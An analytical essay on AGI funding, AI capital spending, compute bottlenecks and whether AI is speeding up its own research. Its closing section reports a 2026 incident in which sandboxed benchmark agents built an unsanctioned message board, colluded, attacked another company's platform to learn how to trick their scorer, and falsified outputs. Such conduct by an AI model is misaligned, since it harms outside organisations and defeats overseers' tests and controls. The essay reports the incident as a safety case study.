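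The median respondent gave AI a 10 percent chance of passing the Turing test by 2020, 50 percent by 2040 and 90 percent by 2075, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, a summary of the journal paper. The extra money moved respondents' estimates by only a few years, and several thought it would slow progress.

The respondents disagreed a lot, which the medians don't show. In a blog post on the survey, Nader Elhefnawy (2010) counted 15 respondents who expected AI to pass the Turing test by the 2040s. Eleven expected superhuman AI by then, but nine answered "never". A third of the respondents expected Nobel-quality science by the 2020s. That looks like a good guess after the mathematical proofs of 2026, although there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics.

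People who go to AGI conferences are probably more optimistic than other AI researchers. At a 2006 conference, 41 percent of a group of academic AI researchers said computers would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 percent said it would take more than 50 years.

A typo is a bigger problem for the funding result. AI Impacts notes that some forms said $1 billion instead of $100 billion, so the results mix answers to two different questions. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how many years $100 billion would have saved. The respondents' reasons for doubting that money would help are more useful than their numbers.

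### Why they doubted that money would help

Many respondents thought AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated researchers, who didn't need large budgets. One argued that the tools for building AGI would depend on earlier tools, and that each generation would take time to mature even in a crash programme. Others worried that money would draw scholars into fundraising and administration, or that a rich establishment would suppress dissenting views. Many also feared that funders would choose badly.

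Several respondents wanted modest grants for many groups with different approaches, which is close to Goertzel's idea of funding a hundred teams. Goertzel and colleagues thought respondents' doubts about massive funding were probably sincere, because these researchers stood to gain the most from it. That argument is fair for the total amount but less convincing for how to divide the money, since many of the respondents would have benefited from small grants to small groups.

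One respondent set out his own plan in a blog post, *How Long Till Human-Level AI? What Do the Experts Say?* (2010). He thought the right people could build AGI in ten years for well under $500 million, but that a government would have trouble identifying them. He therefore proposed spending $2 billion to $4 billion over the decade, most of it, in effect, to find out which approach worked. Several teams would start with $10 million to $30 million each, and the funder would gradually move money to the teams with the most promising results.

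The survey's respondents also estimated how likely the first AI to pass the Turing test was to harm humanity if an open-source project, the US military or a private company built it. Four put the chance above 60 percent in all three cases. Most gave different odds for different builders, but they didn't agree on which was the most dangerous. So even the experts who thought money could speed up AGI did not agree on whose money would make it more likely to be beneficial.

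### The money that came

Private companies have since spent far more than the hypothetical funding in the survey. The two largest figures below are for capital expenditure, or spending on long-lasting assets such as buildings and chips.

| Spending | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| The survey's hypothetical AGI funding | $100 billion |
| Capital expenditure of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, 2025 | nearly $500 billion |
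| Planned capital expenditure of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX, 2026 | up to $828 billion |
| OpenAI's spending on compute, 2025 | about $16 billion |
| OpenAI's planned spending on compute, 2026 | $50 billion |

The 2025 total comes from Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*, which used the companies' financial filings to make their spending figures comparable. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, added up the companies' own spending plans for 2026. Amazon expected to spend the most, at $220 billion. The $2 billion to $4 billion that the respondent wanted for a whole decade is what these five companies now spend in one or two days.

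Inflation makes little difference to the comparison, since $100 billion in 2009 is worth roughly $150 billion today. But the survey asked about AGI research, and much of this spending has other purposes. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026. Companies also use AI chips for a lot of other work, such as selecting the posts and advertisements people see on Instagram. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

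The developers' spending on compute is a closer match, although it includes the cost of serving customers. Anthropic was reportedly spending about $6 billion a quarter by mid-2026. At that rate, Anthropic and OpenAI together would spend about $74 billion a year. Funding for AGI research on the scale the survey imagined therefore probably arrived only around 2026, if it has arrived at all. Much of the progress that attracted the money happened on smaller budgets.

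### What the spending bought

Money has made large amounts of compute available sooner. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later, a 17-fold increase. If OpenAI's budget had stayed fixed and a dollar had bought 1.5 times as much compute each year, the same increase would have taken about seven years.

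The effect is larger over a longer period. At the 2.5-fold annual growth that Genewein and colleagues report, a decade of rising investment multiplies compute by almost 10,000. Falling prices alone would take another 23 years to produce the same increase. The survey's respondents expected extra money to make a few years' difference, which looks much too small if compute was the main bottleneck.

This supports Goertzel's general claim that effort matters, but it counts against the design he chose. The money went to neural networks, which he had played down in a 2010 essay. The survey's respondents hadn't favoured them either. They preferred to integrate several approaches, and probability theory had the most support among the specific techniques. If a government had spent $100 billion a year on these experts' advice, most of the money would probably have gone to approaches other than neural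 networks.

But no one gave a cognitive architecture such as OpenCog a comparable budget, so its slow progress doesn't show what more money would have done for it. Spending and progress on neural networks also rose together partly because progress attracted money. Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023, after ChatGPT had shown investors what language models could do. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion, which helped it pay for more compute.

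The same money would also have bought much less compute in 2009. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute each year, it buys almost 1,000 times as much after 17 years, so $100 billion in 2009 would have bought about as much as $100 million does in 2026. Nobody had invented the transformer yet, either. The respondent who said tools need time to mature had a good point, though a larger budget might have made them mature sooner.

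Events turned out close to what several respondents had recommended. For years, neural networks were one of many approaches with modest funding. In 2012 a small group at the University of Toronto won a major image-recognition contest with a network it had trained on two gaming graphics cards, and companies began moving money towards the approach that was working. The respondent with the ten-year plan had proposed that a funder deliberately follow a similar course.

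### Two crash programmes

Funders who concentrate their money on one large project are betting that they already know what to build. The Manhattan Project and Japan's Fifth Generation project both made this bet, with very different results.

The United States Army took charge of the atomic bomb project in 1942 and tested a bomb in New Mexico in July 1945. By the end of that year the project had cost about $1.9 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. More than 80 percent of the money went to the sites at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made enriched uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, received about 4 percent.

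This division of costs explains a lot about why the money worked. Physicists already had most of the science, so the bottleneck was making enough uranium and plutonium, which is an industrial problem. A government can speed up industrial work by building several factories at once. When copper ran short, the project borrowed more than 14,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury to make coils for its magnets.

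The project also kept alternatives open. In 1944, scientists discovered that plutonium from reactors would go off too early in the simple gun-type bomb they had planned. Los Alamos reorganised around implosion, a harder design it had already begun to study. At Oak Ridge, three methods of enriching uranium competed for resources, but engineers eventually connected them so that each fed the next. The project could afford to pursue several approaches at once, and a single explosion would show whether the plutonium bomb worked.

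Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982 and spent about $400 million over ten years on computers that were supposed to reason and to understand and translate ordinary language. The project chose at the start to build on logic programming, in which a person writes facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. For example, from "Aiko is Ken's mother" and a rule that a mother is a parent, it can conclude that Aiko is Ken's parent.

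The engineers built special machines with hundreds of processors to draw such conclusions in parallel. By 1992 these machines could perform over 100 million logical steps a second, which met the lower end of the original target. But they couldn't hold a conversation, and few people had any use for them. Ordinary computers had meanwhile become much faster and cheaper. The ministry offered the software free to anyone.

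More money would probably not have saved the project. It met its measurable goal of performing logical steps quickly, but that speed turned out to have little to do with understanding language. Specialised hardware made it expensive to change course, and ten years was a long time to stay with a choice made in 1982. The survey's respondents cited the project as a well-funded effort that failed because a single paradigm guided it.

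AI companies today resemble the Manhattan Project in that scaling laws give them some reason to expect a return before they pay for the chips. But no known law gives the amount of compute needed for AGI, and no test would show that AGI had been reached as clearly as the test in New Mexico showed that the bomb worked. Experts can look at the same results and disagree about whether anyone has succeeded, as they did over GPT-6 Astra.

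The companies are also repeating part of the Fifth Generation gamble by putting most of their money into related kinds of neural network. Their chips are more flexible than the Japanese machines because they can run many different learning methods, so the companies can afford to switch methods if the new one suits the chips. But Sutton and Javed's 20-watt agent would need memory hardware that doesn't exist yet.

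### Chips and memory

Even if the scaling companies are right about what to build, they can't turn money into compute as fast as they like. An advanced AI chip needs a logic die to do the calculations, high-bandwidth memory to supply the die with data, and advanced packaging to join the two closely enough for data to move quickly. Only a few manufacturers provide these, and a shortage of any one limits how many chips can be finished.

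Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic. A rich buyer can quickly get more of something by outbidding other users. AI companies could still do that with logic dies, which also go into phones and laptops. But they were already using nearly all the packaging and high-bandwidth memory, so getting more required building more factories.

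Money solved the packaging shortage, but it took time. TSMC, the main supplier, could package about 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes packaging as the main bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025, after which memory became the main bottleneck. By May 2026 all three major suppliers of high-bandwidth memory were effectively sold out, and the shortage was likely to last through 2027. Customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three, and for the lithography machines to equip them.

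Scarcity also makes each chip more expensive. The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Part of that $20 billion paid for the larger memory in newer chips.

Logic chips may be the next part to run short. Epoch AI expects AI chips to take a larger share of capacity at the most advanced factories over the next few years, as designs such as Nvidia's Rubin move to a newer manufacturing process. As AI companies use more of that capacity, they have less to gain by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops.

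The leading developers can still grow for a while by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the total. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, they will have about 80 percent within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the world makes new chips.

### Power and sites

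Chips need electricity and data centres to house them. The data centres OpenAI uses had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and the company expects a "low double-digit" figure in 2027. A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt. Companies can pay more for power that is already available, but new power stations and transmission lines take years to plan and build.

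Meta blamed its higher spending forecast on more expensive components and competition for land, power and skilled workers, according to Tom's Hardware. Part of the increase therefore won't buy any extra computing power. Microsoft had money it couldn't spend on time because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, and in October it lowered its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion. Fitzgerald also reports that Meta has agreed to lease data centres in Texas and Louisiana from 2028 and 2029, which suggests how far ahead companies have to plan.

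Google has also been reserving what it needs well in advance. It told investors that it had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September, after signing multiyear agreements for equipment, leases and energy. These contracts can get one company served before its rivals, but they don't make power stations faster to build.

A company can save time by renting an existing data centre instead of building one. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. Anthropic would pay up to $15 billion a year, almost as much as OpenAI spent on compute in 2025. The deal saved Anthropic construction time, but xAI gave up the use of the same chips, so the world's total computing power didn't change.

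### Investors' patience

How long the companies can pay for all this depends on their profits, lenders and shareholders. Epoch AI compared the cash that five large technology companies earn from their operations with their cash spending on property and equipment. Since GPT-4's release, cash from operations had grown about 23 percent a year and the spending about 70 percent. If both trends continued, the spending would exceed operating cash around the third quarter of 2026.

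Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX all spent more on capital investment than their operations brought in, and only Microsoft had cash left over. Companies in this position can use their savings, borrow or sell new shares, but each option depends on someone believing the spending will eventually pay off.

Investors became less sure of that in the autumn. On 30 October the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly because of the spending and a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel. The Nasdaq closed down 2.9 percent and the S&P 500 down 1.8 percent, the worst day for both since June. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the damage could spread well beyond Silicon Valley if the investments fail, especially as the companies borrow more to pay for them. Their borrowing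 could also make capital more expensive for other businesses.

A fall in share prices doesn't show that the spending was a mistake, and several of the companies told investors in October to expect substantially higher capital expenditure in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft will likely spend a combined $1 trillion. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) found that investment was higher relative to depreciation than at the peak of the dot-com boom, but that the financing was not yet as fragile. Most of the companies now investing have large, profitable businesses, which many dot-com companies never had.

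The growth rate is harder to sustain than the present level of spending. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers can no longer take chips from other users, quadrupling their compute every year would require AI capital expenditure to more than double annually. Even if spending only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, about 7 or 8 percent of the world's present economic output. Investors are unlikely to provide that much unless AI has already made the economy grow much faster. If spending stayed level, companies would keep adding chips for years, and the chips would keep improving, but compute would grow much more slowly than it has since 2023.

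## Whether AI can speed up its own development

A company that can't get more chips can still try to do more research with the ones it has by handing more of the work to AI. By late 2026, AI was clearly saving researchers time. It is less clear how far this can go, because research also needs things that extra artificial researchers don't supply.

### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. In November OpenAI estimated how often coding agents completed researchers' tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results by the time a person would have needed:

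| Length of task for a person | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. Their estimated success rate also varied by type of work. It was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

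OpenAI explained in September how it makes estimates of this kind. An AI agent classifies the outcomes of researchers' sessions with coding agents, and the company sorts the tasks by estimated human time. It drops sessions whose outcome is uncertain, which could inflate the reported success rate. If 20 of every 100 tasks had an uncertain outcome and all 20 were failures, a reported success rate of 46 percent would fall to 37 percent. The AI classifier may also miss the same mistakes the agents miss.

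Researchers also choose which tasks to give to agents. If they learn to avoid the ones that agents usually get wrong, the success rate goes up without the agents getting any better. The success rate could also understate how much the agents have improved, since OpenAI found that its researchers were delegating longer and higher-level work as the year went on.

The unaided rate leaves out much of the useful work AI does with human help. In the six months before the September report, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The AI probably still saved time on those tasks, but someone had to supervise it.

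OpenAI's other measurements mostly count effort. By mid-August its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, but an agent that spends eight hours making no progress adds as much to that total as one that fixes a bug. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, though the company also had much more compute than in 2025. Attendance at office hours may be better evidence. Several teams that held them to help colleagues troubleshoot experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. OpenAI knew of no other human-run support channel that had taken over the questions, so the agents were probably answering them.

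### Trials with and without AI

A randomised trial can show how fast the same people would have worked without AI, which these figures do not. In early 2025, METR gave 16 experienced open-source developers a total of 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use it. They had expected AI to save 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved 20 percent.

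The mistake about their own speed may be the more lasting result, since the tools have improved enormously. It is a reason to be careful with surveys in which staff estimate how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report from Anthropic that relied partly on such a survey, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its reasons included the sample, the wording of the questions, and its own earlier finding that people answer such questions badly.

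METR's follow-up with newer tools found only a small speed-up, with margins of error that include no speed-up. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and AI probably helps most with those tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions automated analysis of agents' transcripts as another source of evidence.

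Both trials tested ordinary software development with tools that are now old, so they don't show that AI barely helps AI researchers in late 2026. A closer test is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. METR (2026) estimated in July that each further 1 percent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. It then spent more than $10,000 on early attempts by agents. METR's "expenditure horizon" measures, in money, how far agents can keep up with human effort, and these agents scored between $0 and $3,000. The runs were preliminary, but they suggest that agents could save researchers a lot of time and still be poor at improving a training method that people had already worked hard on.

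### From faster tasks to faster research

Even if AI did some research tasks perfectly, the time needed for the remaining tasks would limit the speedup. Suppose AI eliminated 46 percent of a researcher's working time. The other 54 percent would remain, so the work would go 1 / 0.54 = 1.85 times as fast. Making the AI faster or more capable at the tasks it had already taken over would not raise that limit.

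OpenAI's 46 percent is a share of tasks, though, and only of those that researchers handed over. A researcher with 60 hours of work might give half of it to agents as ten three-hour tasks. If the agents complete 46 percent of them, they save her 13.8 hours on average. If she spends half an hour per task writing instructions and checking results, she loses 5 of those hours and finishes in 51.2 hours, only 1.17 times as fast as without agents.

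The example could also be too pessimistic. Agents can work at night and try ideas that nobody would otherwise have had time for, and even a failed attempt may leave useful code. More generally, in Jones (2025), an economist's model of AI in research, the gain depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow overall progress.

Coding at Anthropic shows how hard it is to work out the gain from one activity. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR argued that, if each line was worth as much as before, coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Kwa (2026) notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

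If coding became instant, a researcher who used to spend half her time on it could spend twice as long on everything else. If every piece of research needed a fixed amount of code, she would then do at most twice as much research and write at most twice as much code. So if she wrote eight times as much code, either code can partly replace other work, or much of the new code is worth less than the old. If code can partly replace other work, and research output is the square root of the product of code and other work, then eight times the code would mean √8, or about 2.8, times the research, with her time still evenly divided.

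A commenter on Kwa's post reported that their team could test more product ideas than before, and more cheaply, but found good ones about as often as it always had. Judged by lines of code, the team would seem much more productive.

### An estimate of the total speed-up

One way around the problem is to measure how fast a company's models improve, as METR did at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that the models were improving about twice as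 fast as before, but it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR's possible explanations for the 1.4 figure are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The earlier period might also have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress look like acceleration.

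METR guessed that about 80 percent of the speed-up came from AI. It was confident that training compute had not simply grown faster, though it thought other factors had helped in late 2025. AI still could not contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training, so most of the gain presumably came from people working with AI. The index also covers well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to train for, and its benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

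Some readers drew dramatic conclusions. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, stressed that METR had found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judged that progress was several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

Anthropic has its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Broadly, progress has to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automated research has to be a plausible cause. The company told prospective shareholders that it might imminently reach this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought the company already had, and calculated that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration compounded in the simplest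 way. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July, but agreed that the catastrophic risks from them were low. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the review.

The weakest part of the one-year calculation is its assumption that speedups compound. A doubling of the pace could be a one-time gain from coding agents becoming useful, after which progress would continue at the new rate. To show that each speedup leads to another, METR would need to find the pace rising repeatedly, and a year of noisy scores contains barely one rise.

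### When experiments are the bottleneck

Researchers have ideas and write code, but they need compute to find out whether the ideas work. Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a formula called a production function:

Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)

Here Y is research output, K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour, human or artificial, and a is the weight on compute. r describes how easily one input can replace the other, with a lower r making replacement harder. The formula is undefined at r = 0 because 1/r has no value, but as r approaches 0, its value approaches K^a × L^(1 − a).

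Suppose a company gives both inputs equal weight, so a = 0.5, and starts with one unit of each. It then adds more and more AI researchers without buying any more compute for experiments. Its output grows like this:

| Research labour | r = −1 | r = −0.25 | r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 100 times as much | 2.0 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 times as much | 2.0 | 8.3 | 32 |
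| Without limit | at most 2 | at most 16 | no ceiling |

When r is negative, L^r shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and the fixed amount of compute sets a ceiling on the pace of progress. At r = −1 the ceiling is 0.5^(−1) = 2, and at r = −0.25 it is 0.5^(−4) = 16. The same number of artificial researchers could therefore double the pace of progress or multiply it many times over, depending on the value of r, which nobody has measured well.

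In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu fitted two versions of the formula to data they collected on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In the first version, compute and labour were substitutes, which means that r is above 0 and there is no ceiling. The second version took into account that experiments near the frontier get more expensive as the best models get larger, and there compute and labour were complements, with r below 0.

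The two results rest on different assumptions about what counts as an experiment. If small models are enough to test ideas, a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments each year as efficiency improves. If ideas have to be tested at close to full size, the same chips can run fewer experiments as models grow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the largest efficiency gains depend on scale, which supports the second, more pessimistic assumption. But better researchers might choose their experiments more carefully, and AI researchers may eventually do this better than people.

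The history of four companies also can't settle the matter, because they added staff and chips at the same time. The table's three columns would be hard to tell apart anyway, because with ten times the labour they differ by less than a factor of two, and METR's estimates for Anthropic range more widely than that. The differences become obvious only with far more research labour than any company has had.

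A company also can't hold K fixed for free. AI researchers run on chips, often the same kinds that run the experiments, so running more of them can leave less compute for testing their ideas.

Karthik Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) uses this reasoning to challenge METR's 80 percent. Tadepalli assumes that progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, a version with r = 0. If AI makes researchers more productive, compute for experiments becomes more valuable, and the company has a reason to get more of it. If both inputs double, progress doubles, but doubling labour alone would multiply progress by only 2^0.55, or about 1.46. AI would then account for 46 percent of the extra speed. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half.

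This can be true even though METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, because a company can spend more on experiments without enlarging its main training runs. The split depends partly on how one counts, since the company may have bought the chips because AI made them more useful. But it matters for policy, because if experiments account for half of the acceleration, limiting the compute that companies use for research would slow them down considerably, even if their AI researchers kept getting better.

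### When improvement feeds on itself

Whether progress accelerates depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of chips. The first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, after which the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work, they finish it in nine months (12 × 1.5 / 2). The one after that takes under seven months. If this pattern continues, ten doublings, a gain of about 1,000-fold, take less than four years. But if each doubling takes three times as much work as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows down even though AI does all the research.

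In the first case, infinitely many doublings take a total of 48 months, which is what "singularity" means in these models. Genewein and colleagues point out that real systems normally hit obstacles well before this and flatten into S-shaped growth. Nobody knows where the flattening would begin for AI research, and it could come after an enormous amount of progress.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown, to estimate which case applies. Software has probably improved faster, which suggests that fully automated AI research would accelerate and might produce dramatically better systems within months on the same chips. But the human researchers also had rapidly growing compute. If much of the improvement came from that compute, the comparison overstates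 what extra researchers could achieve without more of it.

This is consistent with the rough estimate by Cunningham and colleagues that the feedback is still too weak for runaway growth, because they were describing the present, when AI does only part of the research. Better software immediately provides more agents, but not more of the people who choose research priorities and check results.

The number of researchers who can usefully work at once is also limited. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* warns against inferring the future of the loop from history, because past research efforts grew slowly enough for people to find ways of dividing up the work. In the earlier example, each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last. If twice as many researchers get only 1.4 times as much done, because they duplicate one another's efforts or wait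 for one another's results, the next doubling takes 1.5 / 1.4 times as long, or about 7 percent longer, so progress gradually slows instead of exploding.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year. The estimate depends on how much automation speeds up research at first, how quickly returns diminish and how far software is from its physical limits. It assumes that AI can already do all AI research, so it isn't a forecast for any particular year.

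These models mostly cover software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) connects software to the rest of the economy through two kinds of feedback. In the technological kind, better software helps engineers design better chips, which then run more software research. In the economic kind, automation raises output, and some of the extra money pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if neither is strong enough alone. As a simplified example, suppose better software supplies 70 percent of the extra research effort that the next improvement needs. With software alone, progress slows. If better chips and higher revenue supply another 40 percent, the total is 110 percent of what is needed, and progress accelerates.

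In the paper's simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. Full automation of software research is a huge assumption when OpenAI's agents complete a quarter of their tasks in one category, although the 5 percent looks modest. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't change the outcome if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. Much of the argument depends on that condition. In the production function, a bottleneck matters because one input stays scarce, so it stops mattering if AI can soon supply that input too. People disagree about whether AI will learn the last few tasks quickly.

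World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* says that a model of AI progress has to track compute, software, and the research and investment behind each. The distinction between compute and software matters for timing because a company can copy better software to all of its chips in an afternoon, while a better chip design has to be manufactured first.

### Waiting for experiments and factories

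Genewein and colleagues list several frictions that could slow the loop, including the wait for experiments to finish. Suppose a six-week research cycle consists of two weeks of thinking and coding, then four weeks of training a model to test the idea. If AI did the thinking and coding instantly, the cycle would still take four weeks, a speed-up of 1.5 times. Researchers can shorten the wait by using smaller models or by stopping hopeless runs early. This is harder when a result appears only at full scale, or when an experiment involves chemistry or living things.

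Hardware takes longer still. AI can help design chips, but somebody has to build factories, install machines and manufacture the chips. Large training systems also lose time moving data between chips, so doubling the number of chips doesn't necessarily double the useful work. These delays would limit the chip part of the feedback in Davidson and colleagues' model more than the software part. An explosion that began in software could therefore run for a while on existing hardware before it had to wait for new chips.

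Governments or companies might also slow the loop on purpose. OpenAI's experience suggests that partial restrictions would have less effect than one might expect. On 7 August, after early signs that GPT-6 Astra might have critical hacking abilities, the company required researchers to run it in more secure environments. The following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in its reinforcement-learning workloads fell by 59.2 percent. OpenAI reported that about 85 percent of the freed computing power went to other models.

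### The need for tests that keep up

Genewein and colleagues consider evaluation one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement. A self-improvement loop has to keep the changes that help and reject the rest, so the accuracy of its tests limits how well it can work. Suppose automated researchers propose 1,000 changes, of which 10 are real improvements. A test that passes 90 percent of the good changes and 5 percent of the bad ones will accept 9 good changes and about 50 bad ones, so only about 15 percent of the accepted changes help. Doubling the number of automated researchers would double the number of good and bad changes accepted, and the next generation of researchers would be built with both.

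Real tests are likely to do worse than this, because AI agents can exploit flaws in the scoring, as they did with the proof checker at the simulated mathematics conference. Testers mostly check for behaviour they have thought of, so agents can shift to other behaviour, where the test barely works.

In theory, a system could avoid the problem by rewriting itself only after proving that the new version was better, as the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would. However, the machine would need complete knowledge of itself, and Gödel's incompleteness theorems imply that some true statements about it would have no proof. Developers can already prove some narrower things, such as that new code does the same job as the old code, but they have no formal definition of a better researcher, so they can't prove that a new system is one.

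Comparing AI with people won't work for much longer either, at least where AI becomes better than they are. Genewein and colleagues suggest two alternatives. The first is to have AI produce the tests, for example by having one system set problems for another or by making systems compete. This would scale well, but developers would have to trust the system that sets the problems. The second is to judge AI by open-ended goals such as scientific progress. Those are harder to fake, but real discoveries may be rare, which gives a training process very little to learn from.

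The problem has already begun, because the tasks behind METR's original measurements mostly took people eight hours or less and have been getting too easy for models. METR therefore needs longer tasks, and it has to wait for people to do them to find out how long they take. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure. If that continues, companies may find it difficult to tell whether the loop is accelerating, and AI systems meant to improve themselves will have the same difficulty telling whether they have succeeded.

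## Whether safety work can keep up

When AI research speeds up, people have less time to find out what is wrong with one model before the next arrives. Those who want to go fast think safety can keep up anyway, because they expect people to learn how to make systems safe by building them, AI to do much of the safety research, and any serious danger to show early warning signs. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into computers belonging to other organisations. The agents' developers investigated why, and their findings bear on all three expectations.

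### Learning from the break-ins

Goertzel and Pitt thought ethicists needed working systems to study. In a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei argues that a company can raise the whole industry's standards by showing how to build AI responsibly, and that this works far better if the company is at the frontier. Both arguments depend on developers learning something useful from their most advanced systems.

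In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had given the agents tasks from a cybersecurity benchmark and put each agent in its own sandbox, a closed environment that was supposed to keep it apart from the others. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research found. On 8 July, an agent that had decided its task had no legitimate solution set up an unsanctioned message board. Within a few hours, more than 50 others were using it. About 1,200 agents used it between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack.

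Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat on any of the tasks. But they wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would fail them if it detected signs of cheating. In their written reasoning, agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. Some gave up their own chance of success to collect information for the others. Agents deliberately falsified output in more than 7 percent of the transcripts, though the cases the investigators saw were easy to spot. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

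Probably no one could have worked this out from theory. Researchers had long expected that capable agents might cheat, but hardly anyone would have predicted that hundreds would attack another company because of a check they had imagined. These details matter for prevention because an agent trying to get a good score requires different safeguards from one trying to escape.

But the investigation was small. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to the opening of their report, reposted by beSpacific (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts, mostly from a single week. Their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, but not whether the company's safeguards had worked. The investigators did not examine agents' use of unsanctioned message boards in training from May or a compromise of OpenAI's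 own systems that continued after 13 July, both of which OpenAI has since described.

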